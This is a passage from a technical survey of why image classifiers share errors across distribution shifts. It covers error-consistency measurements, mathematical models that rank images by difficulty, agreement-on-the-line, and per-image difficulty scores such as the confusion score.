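To find out why the networks agreed, Meding and colleagues counted how many of 13 networks classified each test picture correctly. They compared the counts with a binomial distribution, which would result if all pictures were equally difficult and the networks made their errors independently. At an average accuracy of 69%, all 13 networks would then be right on 0.8% of the pictures and all wrong on practically none. The networks were actually all right on 48.2% of the pictures, which the researchers call "trivial", and all wrong on 14.3%, which they call "impossible". Reproducing this pattern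 required a U-shaped distribution of difficulty, with most pictures either very easy or very hard, because a smooth distribution with many easy pictures and progressively fewer hard ones didn't fit either.

A repeat of the count used 11 models chosen to be as different from one another as possible. These included a vision transformer (which lacks the usual convolutional layers), a network trained to resist tampering, a network trained on pictures repainted in artistic styles, and CLIP.

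| Testbed | Right for all | In between | Wrong for all | Right for all if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 ImageNet models (Mania and colleagues) | 27.8% | 67.5% | 4.7% | almost 0% |
| 13 ResNet-18 variants and other networks (Meding and colleagues) | 48.2% | 37.5% | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| 11 very different models, one exception allowed (Meding and colleagues) | 46.0% | 42.5% | 11.5% | 10% |

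The shares depend heavily on the testbed and the counting rule. An image is less likely to be classified correctly by all 66 models than by all 13, especially since the larger testbed included models with accuracies as low as 21%. But in every row, the share of images that all models classify correctly is far higher than it would be if their errors were independent.

Meding and colleagues then removed the trivial and impossible pictures from the test set and compared the models again without retraining them. Kappa fell sharply, often to nearly zero, so models that had seemed alike now looked almost independent. The researchers concluded that the mix of pictures in ImageNet had made the models seem more alike than they were.

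Some of that fall comes from how the pictures were selected. With only two models, removing every picture on which they agree would leave only disagreements, and a weaker form of the same bias remains with 11 or 13 models. Even allowing for this, models appear to share only a coarse order of difficulty. They largely agree on which pictures are easy and which are very hard, but much less on how to rank the ones in between.

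### Shared errors on shifted images

All of these results are in-distribution. Meding and colleagues found similarly high kappas and the same U-shape on two datasets besides ImageNet, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and a set of artificial noise images, but they trained and tested new networks on each dataset, so neither involved a shift. Mania and Sra measured dominance only on the original test sets.

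The most direct evidence from shifted images comes from three studies led by Robert Geirhos, though most of their pictures are altered photographs rather than newly collected ones. *Beyond accuracy* tested 16 ImageNet-trained networks on line drawings made with an edge detector, black silhouettes, and "cue conflict" pictures, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The networks had to assign each picture to one of 16 broad categories.

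Meding and colleagues report average kappas between networks of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.67 on the three kinds of picture. These values are a little lower than the 0.7 for photographs, though the comparison is rough because the networks and the number of classes differ. The highest kappa for any pair, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which have different designs and very different depths. A large part of the agreement between models therefore remains after a severe shift. This supports the strongest claim about hard images more directly than any linear trend in accuracies could.

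However, the shift was so severe that these networks failed on most of the pictures. They scored between 12% and 27% on cue conflict pictures, where people averaged 78%, and between 14% and 38% on line drawings, where people averaged 87%. With accuracies that low, a high kappa mainly means that the networks recognised the same few pictures. The results also concern agreement within each altered set, so they don't show that a photograph most networks missed was still among the hardest once it had become a silhouette.

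Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020) asked in *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* whether the agreement came from learning with labels. Self-supervised networks learn from unlabelled pictures, for example by matching two altered copies of a picture. On the same three kinds of picture, eight self-supervised networks agreed with 24 networks trained with labels as closely as the networks in each group agreed among themselves. This greatly reduces the role labels could play but doesn't rule it out, because each self-supervised network's answers came from a final layer trained with ImageNet's labels.

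Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, extended an earlier comparison to 52 models and 17 shifted datasets, with shifts such as noise, blur, rotation and changes of colour or style. On sketches, most models made errors that were highly consistent with one another, whatever their architecture or training objective. Some models trained on hundreds of millions of images, including CLIP, were exceptions.

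People and networks find different pictures hard. On cue conflict pictures, the average kappa was 0.33 between two people but 0.07 between a person and the widely used network ResNet-50. If the networks had failed because some pictures were unclear, people should have struggled with the same ones, so the networks must share something that people lack. Texture is a likely candidate on cue conflict pictures. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to answer "elephant" for the cat with an elephant's skin, which counts as an error because the correct answer is the shape. Texture is then a misleading cue of the kind the rival explanation proposes. It explains less about errors on line drawings and silhouettes, which contain no second object's texture.

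Individual kappa values from these experiments are somewhat uncertain because there were only 160 line drawings and 160 silhouettes. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) calculated confidence intervals for the kappas between models and people in Geirhos's benchmark and found them so wide that no model was clearly distinguishable from its neighbours in the ranking. The broader finding that people agree with one another more than models agree with people still held.

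Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that models still share errors, although much of it covers narrower tasks. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) tested ten architectures on hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths of light for every pixel, and kept the training and test areas of the scene apart. That separation creates a milder shift than turning photographs into line drawings. All ten models misclassified the same 1,779 pixels. The number of pixels fell as the number of models that missed them rose to six, then climbed again at nine and ten, much like the hard end of Meding and colleagues' U-shape. Every model still misclassified 1,156 of the 1,779 pixels in all five training runs with different random seeds. Almost all the pixels that every model missed belonged to two classes, so the cause may be specific to those classes rather than a general scale of difficulty.

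Li found that backgrounds that mislead one classifier can also mislead others, a case closer to ordinary image classification. Each of the 40 classifiers came from a different architecture family, so near-copies of one network can't account for the shared errors.

The difference between models and people has also persisted. *LAION-C* (2025) introduced shifted images meant to be unfamiliar even to models trained on web-scale data. On these images, kappas between models and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45.

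### Possible causes of shared errors

A high kappa shows that two models fail together but doesn't explain why. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026), all the models misclassified the same 823 skin images. Across 100,000 random shuffles of the errors, the number of images that every model missed was typically between 0 and 3, so chance doesn't explain the overlap. The study lists features of the images, biases from training, and shared training data and architectures as possible causes.

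Wrong labels are the simplest possible explanation, because they count against every model that recognises the object. Meding and colleagues cite an estimate that about 6% of ImageNet's test labels are wrong. Suppose that two models fail on all of those pictures and are each right on 85% of the rest, with independent errors. Each would score 80%, and their kappa would be about 0.25 even though they share no real difficulty. That is enough to matter, but well below 0.7. Meding and colleagues also found that pictures flagged as probably mislabelled made up only a small part of the impossible group.

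*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) estimates that test sets derived from ImageNet have label error rates 1.7 to 5.8 times as high as ImageNet's own. The estimate uses two models, GPT-5.4 and the image-and-text model SigLIP2-g, chosen because their errors are uncorrelated. At least some pairs of recent models therefore apparently don't share the errors that models usually have in common.

Shared training data could explain much more of the agreement between models. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that any sufficiently flexible network will learn the same shortcuts from the same pictures. If so, changing the training data should reduce agreement more than changing the architecture. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with VGG-16, which has a different architecture but was trained on the same data, and with a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet, whose pictures have been repainted to replace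 their natural textures.

| Test pictures | κ: different architecture, same data | κ: same architecture, different data |
|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Stylised pictures | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Line drawings | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Silhouettes | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Cue conflict | 0.59 | 0.27 |

The training data mattered more on all five sets, though only slightly on silhouettes. The 0.09 for stylised pictures probably exaggerates the effect. Those pictures are in-distribution for the network trained on Stylized-ImageNet, so it should be much more accurate on them, and a large gap in accuracy limits how high kappa can be. Flexibility also seemed to matter, as the shortcut explanation predicts. ResNet-50's kappa ranged from 0.41 to 0.68 with a vision transformer, but only from 0.14 to 0.44 with BagNet-9, which can use only small patches of a picture.

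Two models can share errors even when they were trained on different pictures. Meding and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of ImageNet, and these agreed about as closely as the other variants. However, both halves came from the same source and would contain the same cues, so the agreement could come from shortcuts that both networks learned, from difficulty in the test pictures, or both.

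The artificial noise images give the clearest case of difficulty that comes from the images themselves. Each of the 100 classes consisted of random pixels whose standard deviation equalled the class number, from 1 to 100. Classes 1 and 2 are easy to tell apart because one varies twice as much as the other, but classes 99 and 100 are almost identical. The statistical distance between neighbouring classes predicted the networks' accuracy on them very well. The images contain no objects or backgrounds, and the researchers generated the labels along with the pixels, so neither misleading backgrounds nor annotators' mistakes could have caused the difficulty.

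In models that combine vision and language, shared errors may have little to do with how hard the picture is to see. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) describes examples where three independently trained models confidently gave the same wrong answer about a picture without using the relevant visual evidence.

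## Mathematical models that rank images by difficulty

Classifiers make many of the same errors, and when their accuracy after a shift is plotted against their accuracy before it, the points often lie close to a line. A single ranking of images by difficulty, shared by all classifiers, could explain both facts. Several groups have tried to derive the line mathematically, some by assuming a difficulty ranking and some without one.

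### One skill number and one difficulty number

Recht and colleagues give each image a difficulty τ and each classifier a skill s, both on the same scale. The chance that the classifier gets the image right is Φ(s − τ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The chance is 50% when skill equals difficulty, 84% when skill is higher by 1, and 16% when it is lower by 1. Within a test set, difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ².

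A classifier's accuracy is the average of Φ(s − τ) over the test set. This average has a simple form because Φ(s − τ) is itself a probability: the chance that a standard normal random number Z falls below s − τ, or equivalently that Z + τ falls below s. Both Z and τ are normal, so their sum is normal too, with mean μ and variance σ² + 1. Therefore

accuracy = Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)).

The probit scale undoes Φ and leaves (s − μ)/√(σ² + 1), which is a linear function of skill. Now take an original test set with mean μ₁ and variance σ₁², and a new one with μ₂ and σ₂². Solving the first set's equation for s and substituting the result into the second gives

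probit of new accuracy = u × probit of original accuracy + v,

with slope u = √(σ₁² + 1)/√(σ₂² + 1) and intercept v = (μ₁ − μ₂)/√(σ₂² + 1).

The equation no longer includes skill, so every classifier lies on the same line whatever its design. In the table, σ is 1 for both sets and the mean difficulty rises from 0 to 0.5. The losses are calculated from unrounded accuracies.

| Skill | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Loss in points |
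|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63.8% | 50.0% | 13.8 |
| 1.5 | 85.6% | 76.0% | 9.5 |
| 2.5 | 96.1% | 92.1% | 4.0 |

The ranking stays the same, and each classifier moves down by 0.35 on the probit scale. But in percentage points the best classifier loses the least, and its lead over the middle one grows from 10.6 to 16.1 points. Recht and colleagues saw the same pattern on their rebuilt test sets. A test set that is harder by the same amount for every classifier can produce this pattern, even if the better classifiers have no special robustness.

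Accuracy can also fall when the average image is no harder. If the mean difficulty stays at 0 but σ rises from 1 to √3, the slope drops to 0.71. The classifier with skill 1.5 then falls from 85.6% to 77.3%, and the one with skill 2.5 falls from 96.1% to 89.4%. Both lose accuracy because the new set has more very hard images, while its extra easy images raise accuracy only slightly.

We can infer little from the line about how much difficulty varies within a test set. The slope is 1 whenever σ is the same for both sets, even if σ is 0 and all the images in a set are equally hard. In that case, classifiers that err independently would share no more errors than expected by chance, but their accuracies would still form a perfect line.

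Shared errors are more informative. Take two classifiers that are each right half the time and whose errors are independent once an image's difficulty is fixed. Their error consistency is

κ = (2/π) arcsin(σ²/(σ² + 1)).

This gives a kappa of 0.33 when σ is 1. A kappa of 0.7, about what Meding and colleagues measured between ImageNet networks, requires a σ of about 2.9. At that spread, such a classifier's chance of being right is below 10% or above 90% on about two-thirds of the images, which resembles the U-shape that Meding and colleagues found. The skill-and-difficulty model can therefore fit both the linear trends and the shared errors, but only the shared errors require images to differ widely in difficulty.

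Recht and colleagues describe their choice of Φ as somewhat arbitrary, since other S-shaped curves are also plausible. Educational testing uses a similar model called item response theory, which estimates students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of answers. In its simplest version, a classifier of ability θ correctly classifies an image of difficulty b with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b)). Ramachandran, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluation of Vision Datasets and Models using Human Competency Frameworks*, applied item response theory to 91 classifiers and the ImageNet validation images.

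The fitted model's expected number of correct answers was typically within about 160 of the actual number, or 0.3% of the 50,000 images. This is a weak test of the theory because the method estimates each classifier's ability from the same answers used to test the model. Ramachandran and colleagues consider a single ability number a weak assumption, since classifiers can be good at different things. In their preliminary results, versions with several abilities fit the data better.

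### Better classifiers that keep the weaker ones' correct answers

Mania and Sra derive an approximate line without using skill numbers or normal distributions. They first assume that better classifiers get right nearly everything that weaker ones do, meaning that every pair's dominance probability on the original test set is at most some small number ζ. If ζ is 0, they call the classifiers "ordered".

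The second assumption limits how much the shift can change the joint results of any three classifiers. Each image produces one of eight patterns of right and wrong answers. Two of these, all right and all wrong, don't matter, because a change in either moves all three accuracies up or down together. For each of the other six, let p be its probability on the original test set and q its probability on the new one. Then

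(1 − δ₁)p − ν₁ ≤ q ≤ (1 + δ₂)p + ν₂.

The two δs limit proportional changes, and the two νs allow small absolute ones.

Three ordered classifiers with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% illustrate why the assumptions work together. The middle classifier correctly labels one group of images, 10% of the test set, that the worst one gets wrong. The best classifier correctly labels another 10% that the middle one gets wrong. If the shift enlarges both groups to 12%, the new accuracies still rise in equal steps, so the three points lie on a straight line. The points stop lying on a straight line only if the two groups change by different factors, and the δs limit how much those factors can differ.

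For the general case, call the original accuracies a₁ ≤ a₂ ≤ a₃ and draw a line through the points for the worst and best classifiers. If the three are ordered, the middle one's vertical distance from that line, its residual r, satisfies

r ≤ (δ₁ + δ₂)/2 × 2(a₃ − a₂)(a₂ − a₁)/(a₃ − a₁) + max(ν₁, ν₂) + [1 + max(a₃ − a₂, a₂ − a₁)/(a₃ − a₁)] × ν₂.

The limit is the average of the two proportional changes, multiplied by the harmonic mean of the two gaps in accuracy, plus an allowance for absolute changes. The harmonic mean is small if either gap is small, so a classifier whose accuracy is close to that of the best or worst classifier must stay close to the line.

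Mania and Sra measured the shift from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 with 66 classifiers, which form 274,560 patterns of this kind. The values δ₁ = 0.31, δ₂ = 0.38, ν₁ = 0.005 and ν₂ = 0.008 cover all of them. For ordered classifiers with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, the residual is then at most 0.345 × 0.1 + 0.008 + 1.5 × 0.008 ≈ 0.055, or 5.5 percentage points.

Neither assumption is enough alone, as two counterexamples show.

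| | Ordered, but a large shift | A limited shift, but not ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracies | 60%, 70%, 80% | 60%, 70%, 80% |
| How the errors overlap | Each classifier gets right everything the weaker ones do, on both sets | Errors are independent on the original set |
| New accuracies | 50%, 90%, 90% | 64.6%, 57.3%, 82.6% |
| Residual of the middle classifier | 0.200 | 0.163 |

In the first example, the images that only the two better classifiers get right make up 10% of the original test set and 40% of the new one, which has no images that only the best classifier gets right. The classifiers share an order of difficulty on both test sets, but their accuracies don't fall on a straight line. A shared order only ensures that a weaker classifier doesn't overtake a better one.

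The second example stays within the limits measured for ImageNetV2, but the middle classifier drops to last place. Its residual is 0.163, about three times the 0.055 allowed for ordered classifiers. The dominance probabilities reach 0.18, twice the largest value found among the ImageNet classifiers.

Real classifiers are only roughly ordered. When Mania and Sra set ζ to 0.05, which covers about three-quarters of the ImageNet pairs, a numerical search raised the limit on the residual from 5.5 to 8.4 points. The theorem therefore survives some exceptions, but it explains a rough line better than a precise one. For a whole set of ordered classifiers, the guarantee is that some line passes within

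(25/64) × (highest accuracy − lowest accuracy) × (δ₁ + δ₂)/2 + 3 × max(ν₁, ν₂)

of every point. With accuracies from 21% to 83%, that comes to almost 11 points, whereas the largest distance from an ordinary straight line on ImageNetV2 was 4.4 points. On the probit scale, the fit was better still, with a largest distance of about one point.

The result is weaker for CIFAR-10.1, where δ₂ must be 1.7 to cover every pattern. Mania and Sra acknowledge that this would give a poor guarantee, though only rare patterns require such a high value. The observed trend on CIFAR-10.1 is about as close to linear as the one on ImageNetV2, so these two assumptions probably don't fully explain it.

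They also found that, on ImageNetV2, a line made of two straight pieces fits almost as well as the probit line, with an R² of 0.997 against 0.998. A good probit fit is therefore poor evidence for Recht and colleagues' assumption that difficulties are normally distributed.

The second assumption already includes much of the claim that the order of difficulty stays the same after the shift. If classifiers are ordered, a weaker one is never right on an image that a better one gets wrong, so p is 0 for every pattern in which this happens. The assumption then limits each of these patterns to at most ν₂, or 0.8%, of the new images. Mania and Sra checked results on both test sets and found that this limit held for ImageNetV2, but their check does not explain why.

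### Straight lines without an order of difficulty

Miller and colleagues derive a line from assumptions about the images alone. Each image is a list of d numbers, called features, and belongs to one of two equally common classes. The classes have averages m and −m, and their images scatter around these averages with noise of size η in every direction. A linear classifier multiplies the features by weights w, adds the results and picks a class by the sign of the sum. Its accuracy is Φ(w·m/(η|w|)), which depends on how closely w points along m.

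The shift multiplies m by α and the noise by γ, and also moves m by a distance β in a random direction. When there are many features, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the weights of any classifier chosen without knowledge of it, so the move hardly affects accuracy. With probability at least 1 − ε,

|probit of new accuracy − (α/γ) × probit of original accuracy| ≤ (β/(γη)) × √(2 log(2/ε)/d).

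The right-hand side shrinks towards 0 as d grows, leaving a line with slope α/γ.

Classifiers can fall on this line without finding the same images hard, as an invented example shows. Let the length of m be ten times the noise. Two classifiers each have weights of length 1, with a component of 0.1 along m and the rest in unrelated random directions. Both are right on Φ(1) = 84.1% of images. A better classifier, with a component of 0.2 along m, is right on 97.7%. If the shift halves m, the first two fall to 69.1% and the third to 84.1%, so all three lie exactly on a probit line with slope 0.5. But within each class, the correlation between the first two classifiers' sums is only about 0.01, so their errors are practically independent.

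According to the Gaussian theory, a line should appear if the shift scales all the correlations among features by the same factor, and should break if the shift changes their pattern. The noise tests on CIFAR-10 support this, since the trend was much straighter when the noise had the same pixel correlations as the images. The skill-and-difficulty model does not represent pixels, so it could describe that difference afterwards but not predict it. The proof of the Gaussian theory covers only linear classifiers and two classes, although nearest-neighbour and random-feature classifiers followed the same line in a simulation.

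LeJeune, Liu and Heckel (2024), in *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization*, derive how error rates before and after a shift are related for linear classifiers trained with a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights. The shift changes the distribution of the features but not the rule that assigns labels. As the numbers of features and training examples grow together, random effects average out, and a classifier's error rate on the original data determines its error rate on the new data, whatever its training loss, training set size or penalty strength.

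If the shift brings in no relevant features that were absent from training, the original error rate E and the new one E′ satisfy

log tan(πE′) = log tan(πE) + ½ log h.

The number h describes how the shift changes the task. It is above 1 when the new data put more weight on features the classifier learned poorly in training, and below 1 when they put more weight on features it learned well. With h = 4, error rates of 5%, 10% and 20% become about 9.8%, 18.3% and 30.8%. After rescaling, the log-tangent curve differs from the probit curve by at most 0.01, so the two would be hard to tell apart on a plot of real accuracies.

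This derivation does not rank the images by difficulty. The trained weights amount to a multiple of the correct weights plus random noise, and two classifiers with equal error rates can have different noise and so misclassify different images. With some other penalties, the relation fails for shifts that make the task itself harder or easier. It can also fail if performance is measured by logistic loss instead of error rate.

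LeJeune and colleagues also expect different curves for classifiers that represent images differently. They trained seven networks to tell even from odd handwritten digits and tested them on a harder digit collection. The theory fitted every network except ResNet-50 well, but each network needed its own curve. Separate curves are harder to reconcile with the results on CIFAR-10.2, where more than a thousand very different classifiers lie on one line. A common scale of difficulty explains that line more naturally.

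Misleading cues can break the trend altogether. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) gives three conditions that together are enough to break it in a linear classifier: the classifier puts real weight on features irrelevant to the true label, the shift pushes those features in the direction that lowers its accuracy, and its decisions have only a small margin.

Other work measures how often classifiers agree separately from how accurate they are. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reported that where networks' accuracies form a line, the rate at which pairs of networks give the same answer also forms a line, with the same slope and intercept. Since measuring agreement requires no labels, researchers can use it to estimate accuracy on unlabelled shifted data. However, *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023) found that in another simple setting, the lines for disagreement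 and error could have different intercepts.

*Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data* (Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter, 2025) studies when the accuracy and agreement lines coincide, using nearly the same Gaussian setting as Miller and colleagues. If the shift only rescales m and the noise, any collection of linear classifiers lies exactly on the accuracy line, however similar the classifiers are. Agreement follows the same line only if the similarity between classifiers is within a certain range, which narrows and moves towards 0 as the shift grows. For two classifiers with 84% accuracy and a shift that halves m, the paper's formula gives a range of about 0.04 to 0.26, where 1 means that the classifiers are identical for this purpose.

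Baek and colleagues found a similar separation on real images. They trained linear classifiers on CLIP features and tested them on 19 kinds of corrupted CIFAR-10 images. On six kinds, agreement followed a line noticeably less closely than accuracy did. With Gaussian noise, R² was 0.93 for accuracy and 0.78 for agreement.

A common order of difficulty thus predicts a linear trend, provided that the shift is moderate or the difficulties follow suitable distributions, but a linear trend doesn't prove that such an order exists. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of gradually strengthening shifts, found that larger networks' better out-of-distribution accuracy could be explained by their better in-distribution accuracy and not by their number of parameters. This result doesn't prove that a common order exists either, because both a single skill number per classifier and the Gaussian theories would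 explain it.

### A prediction for single images

In *Deconstructing Distributions*, Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) prove that, under the skill-and-difficulty model, all classifiers must rank images by difficulty in the same order and no image may get harder as classifiers improve. The second result holds because raising skill s raises Φ(s − τ) for every difficulty τ, on both original and shifted images.

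One of these consequences can hold without the other. Another version of item response theory multiplies θ − b by a positive number that differs between images and sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. Suppose two images both have difficulty 1, with multipliers of 2 and 0.5. A classifier of ability 0 gets the first right 12% of the time and the second 38%, while one of ability 2 gets them right 88% and 62% of the time. Both images are easier for the more able classifier, but their order of difficulty is reversed. Evidence that the order differs between classifiers would therefore not show whether any image gets harder as ability rises.

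The Gaussian theories allow some images to get harder as classifiers improve. Baek and colleagues build their classifiers by mixing the best possible weights with random ones, and improve them by increasing the share of the best weights. Suppose m is twice as long as the noise, so that even the best classifier misses 2.3% of images. Those images lie on the wrong side of its boundary and look more like the other class. For an image half a noise unit beyond the boundary, the chance of a correct answer falls from about 39% to 15% as overall accuracy rises from 84% to 96%. The accuracies still form an exact line if the shift only rescales m or the noise. Images that get harder would therefore be evidence against the skill-and-difficulty model, but not against every explanation of the line.

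If no image got harder, that would only weakly support the skill-and-difficulty model, because other theories make the same prediction. Kaplun and colleagues prove that Bayesian inference, which updates probabilities as evidence arrives, also never becomes less accurate on an image when given more data. Their result applies to accuracy averaged over the labels the image could have, and it requires correct starting assumptions about the data.

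The model allows a weaker classifier to sometimes get an image right when a better one gets it wrong, so a proper test has to compare probabilities. On an image of difficulty 1, a classifier with skill 1.5 succeeds 69% of the time and one with skill 2.5 succeeds 93% of the time. If their errors are otherwise independent, the weaker one will be right and the better one wrong in about 5% of trials. Researchers need to train many classifiers at each level of accuracy and check whether the share that gets a given image right ever falls as accuracy rises. Kaplun and colleagues did this and found images for which the share falls.

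## Difficulty scores for single images

Counting how many trained classifiers get an image right is a slow way to measure its difficulty, and it works only if someone has labelled the image. Researchers have proposed many other difficulty scores, mostly to find training images that a network learns late or that have the wrong label. Some of these scores need no label for the image, so researchers can use them to split a shifted test set into easy and hard groups. The mixture account requires a split like this, made without using the models' errors on that test set.

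### How the main scores work

The C-score, or consistency score, is the share of networks that classify an image correctly after training without it. Each network trains on a different random part of the dataset, so an image scores high only if networks can learn to recognise it from the other images. Reliable estimates require many networks. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, trained 250 networks, each on a random 90% of CIFAR-10, so for each image, about 25 networks had trained without it.

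A forgetting event occurs each time a network's answer for a training image changes from right to wrong during training. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018) found that the number of forgetting events per image was stable across random seeds. Frequently forgotten images tended to be misclassified by a wide margin (rank correlation −0.74), but forgetting was only moderately correlated with how late the networks first learned an image (0.56).

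Baldock and colleagues introduced prediction depth, which measures how far into a network an image must pass before the predicted class stops changing. At the input and after each layer, they find the 30 training images whose representations are nearest to the image's and take the most common class among them. The depth is the earliest layer from which all these classes match the network's final answer. If the classes from the input onwards are cat, dog, cat, dog, dog and the final answer is dog, the depth is 3, counting the input as 0. The image needs no label, because the calculation uses the network's own answer, whether or not it is correct.

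The variance of gradients score is the variance of each pixel's gradient over the course of training, averaged over all pixels. A pixel's gradient measures how strongly a small change in that pixel would change the network's output. Typical pictures of a class tend to have low scores and unusual ones high scores.

| Score | Sign of a hard image | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| C-score | Low | The image's label and many networks trained without the image |
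| Forgetting events | Many | The label and a record of the network's answers during training; training images only |
| Prediction depth | Late layer | The internal layers of one trained network and its labelled training set |
| Variance of gradients | High | Pixel gradients from several points in training |
| Confusion score | High | Class probabilities from several networks throughout training |

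### How far the scores agree

In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) compared ten difficulty scores on CIFAR-10's training images, most of them averaged over 40 training runs of a small ResNet. Their main comparison included forgetting events and variance of gradients, but not the C-score or prediction depth. Every pair of scores had a rank correlation above 0.6. A single dimension accounted for about 85% of the variation, and all ten scores contributed to it almost equally. Some of this agreement is unsurprising because several of the scores summarize the same network outputs in different ways.

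The averages are much more stable than the scores from a few runs. When Kwok and colleagues compared two sets of five runs, the median change in a picture's rank was 3–10% of the dataset, depending on the score, or 1,500 to 5,000 places among 50,000 training pictures. Between 5% and 20% of the pictures were in the easier half for one set of runs and the harder half for the other. Most scores also varied more for hard pictures than for easy ones.

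The network's design also affects the scores. For most types of score, the values for eight well-chosen pictures were enough to tell a VGG network from a ResNet every time. Kwok and colleagues conclude that only a minority of pictures have scores that don't depend on the model. This fits the coarse order of difficulty that Meding and colleagues found.

Baldock and colleagues provide the evidence on prediction depth and the C-score. When the answer for an unseen picture settled in an early layer, nearly all networks gave the same answer, usually the correct one. When it settled in a late layer, the answer depended more on the random seed and the choice of training pictures. But for some pictures the answer settled early and the C-score was still close to 0, because almost every network confidently chose the same wrong class. Such pictures are easy by a score based on uncertainty but hard by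 one based on correct answers.

### The confusion score

Şimşek and colleagues wanted a score that works for any image, in or out of distribution. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting values and the order of the training pictures. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), every network gives an image x a probability for each of the ten classes. The score takes three steps. With M networks, the average probabilities at epoch t are

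p_t(x) = (1/M) Σ_i f_t^(i)(x),

where f_t^(i)(x) is the list of probabilities from network i. The entropy of this average measures how widely it spreads over the classes j:

s_t(x) = −Σ_j p_t^j(x) log p_t^j(x).

The confusion score is the average entropy over all T epochs:

s(x) = (1/T) Σ_t s_t(x).

For a single epoch and two networks, the entropy works out as follows.

| Network 1 | Network 2 | Average | Entropy |
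|---|---|---|---|
| Ship 100% | Ship 100% | Ship 100% | 0 |
| Cat 100% | Dog 100% | Cat 50%, dog 50% | 0.69 |
| Cat 50%, dog 50% | Cat 50%, dog 50% | Cat 50%, dog 50% | 0.69 |
| 10% for every class | 10% for every class | 10% for every class | 2.30 |

The score rises when the networks disagree, but also when they all have low confidence, as in the third row, although Şimşek and colleagues describe it as a measure of disagreement. It is 0 when every network gives the same class a probability of 1, even if that class is wrong.

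Averaging over epochs removes noise, since the entropy of a single image can fluctuate a lot during training. It also makes the score depend on the order in which networks learn the images. After one epoch, most images have entropies near the maximum of 2.30. The entropies of the easiest images drop within a few epochs and stay low, while those of difficult images stay high for longer, which raises their averages.

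All three shifted test sets had higher mean scores than CIFAR-10. The table also gives the networks' accuracy and the share of images that fewer than a third of 70 LeNets (small, early convolutional networks) classified correctly. This share is a cruder measure of difficulty and, unlike the scores, uses labels.

| Test set | Mean confusion score | ResNet-18 accuracy after 100 epochs | Images that fewer than a third of LeNets get right |
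|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.357 | 83% | 18.5% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.550 | 71% | 32% |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.538 | 69% | 35% |
| CINIC-10 | 0.640 | 57% | 43% |

The scores and accuracies don't match perfectly. CIFAR-10.1 has a slightly higher mean score than CIFAR-10.2, yet the networks did slightly better on it. Wrong labels could explain this mismatch, because they lower accuracy without reducing the networks' confidence.

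Most of the accuracy drop came from high-scoring images, because each shifted set had a smaller share of images in the lowest-scoring group and error rates rose steeply with the score. This was true of the ResNets and LeNets, but the errors of simple feedforward networks, which lack convolutional layers, were spread more evenly. All three designs had similar error rates on the highest-scoring images, many of which were greyscale, had unusual colours, or showed an object without a defining part, such as an airplane with no visible wings or tail.

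Şimşek and colleagues also suggest a preliminary formula for a model's accuracy on images with score s:

accuracy ≈ C^(α − 1) × e^(−αs).

C is the number of classes, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the model's complexity. With ten classes and α = 1, accuracy is 100% at a score of 0 and 50% at a score of 0.69. With α = 0.9, accuracy at those two scores is 79% and 43%. At the maximum score of 2.30, every model is right 10% of the time, no better than guessing. This is another version of the skill-and-difficulty model, with α as skill and s as difficulty. It also implies that no group of images gets harder as models improve.

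The confusion score can't show whether shifted images are harder or merely different. A network's predictions may be uncertain because an image is unclear or because the training data contained nothing like it. Training the networks on CINIC-10's own training images might well have made their predictions on its test images more certain.

### Predicting accuracy on a shifted test set

If images with similar scores are equally hard wherever they come from, the scores should predict accuracy after a shift. Şimşek and colleagues divided the range of scores into 40 equal bands and measured each model's accuracy within each band on the CIFAR-10 test set. They then averaged these accuracies again, this time weighting each band by its share of the shifted test set:

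predicted OOD accuracy = Σ_i β_i a_i,

where a_i is the model's in-distribution accuracy in band i and β_i is that band's share of the shifted images. The method needs labels for the original test images but not for the shifted ones, and it is one of several ways to estimate accuracy on unlabelled data.

Suppose there are only two bands, and a model correctly classifies 95% of low-scoring images and 50% of high-scoring ones. If 80% of the original test images are low-scoring, the model's accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%. If 60% of the shifted images are low-scoring, its predicted accuracy on them is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%.

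Şimşek and colleagues tested the method on 410 networks, ranging from feedforward networks with two units per layer to ResNet-101. The predictions reproduced the roughly linear relation between accuracy on CIFAR-10 and accuracy on the shifted sets, and were most accurate for CIFAR-10.1 and least accurate for CINIC-10.

The method goes wrong when networks make confident mistakes. Besides the airplanes over the sea, Şimşek and colleagues found low-scoring pictures of dogs with pointed ears that the networks took for cats, and of birds with spread wings against a blue sky that they took for airplanes. Many of the supposed errors on trucks were pictures of cars mislabeled as trucks. If such cases are more common after the shift, accuracy falls within the low-scoring band, though the method assumes it won't. In the example, if accuracy on low-scoring images fell from 95% to 85%, overall accuracy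 would be 71% instead of the predicted 77%.

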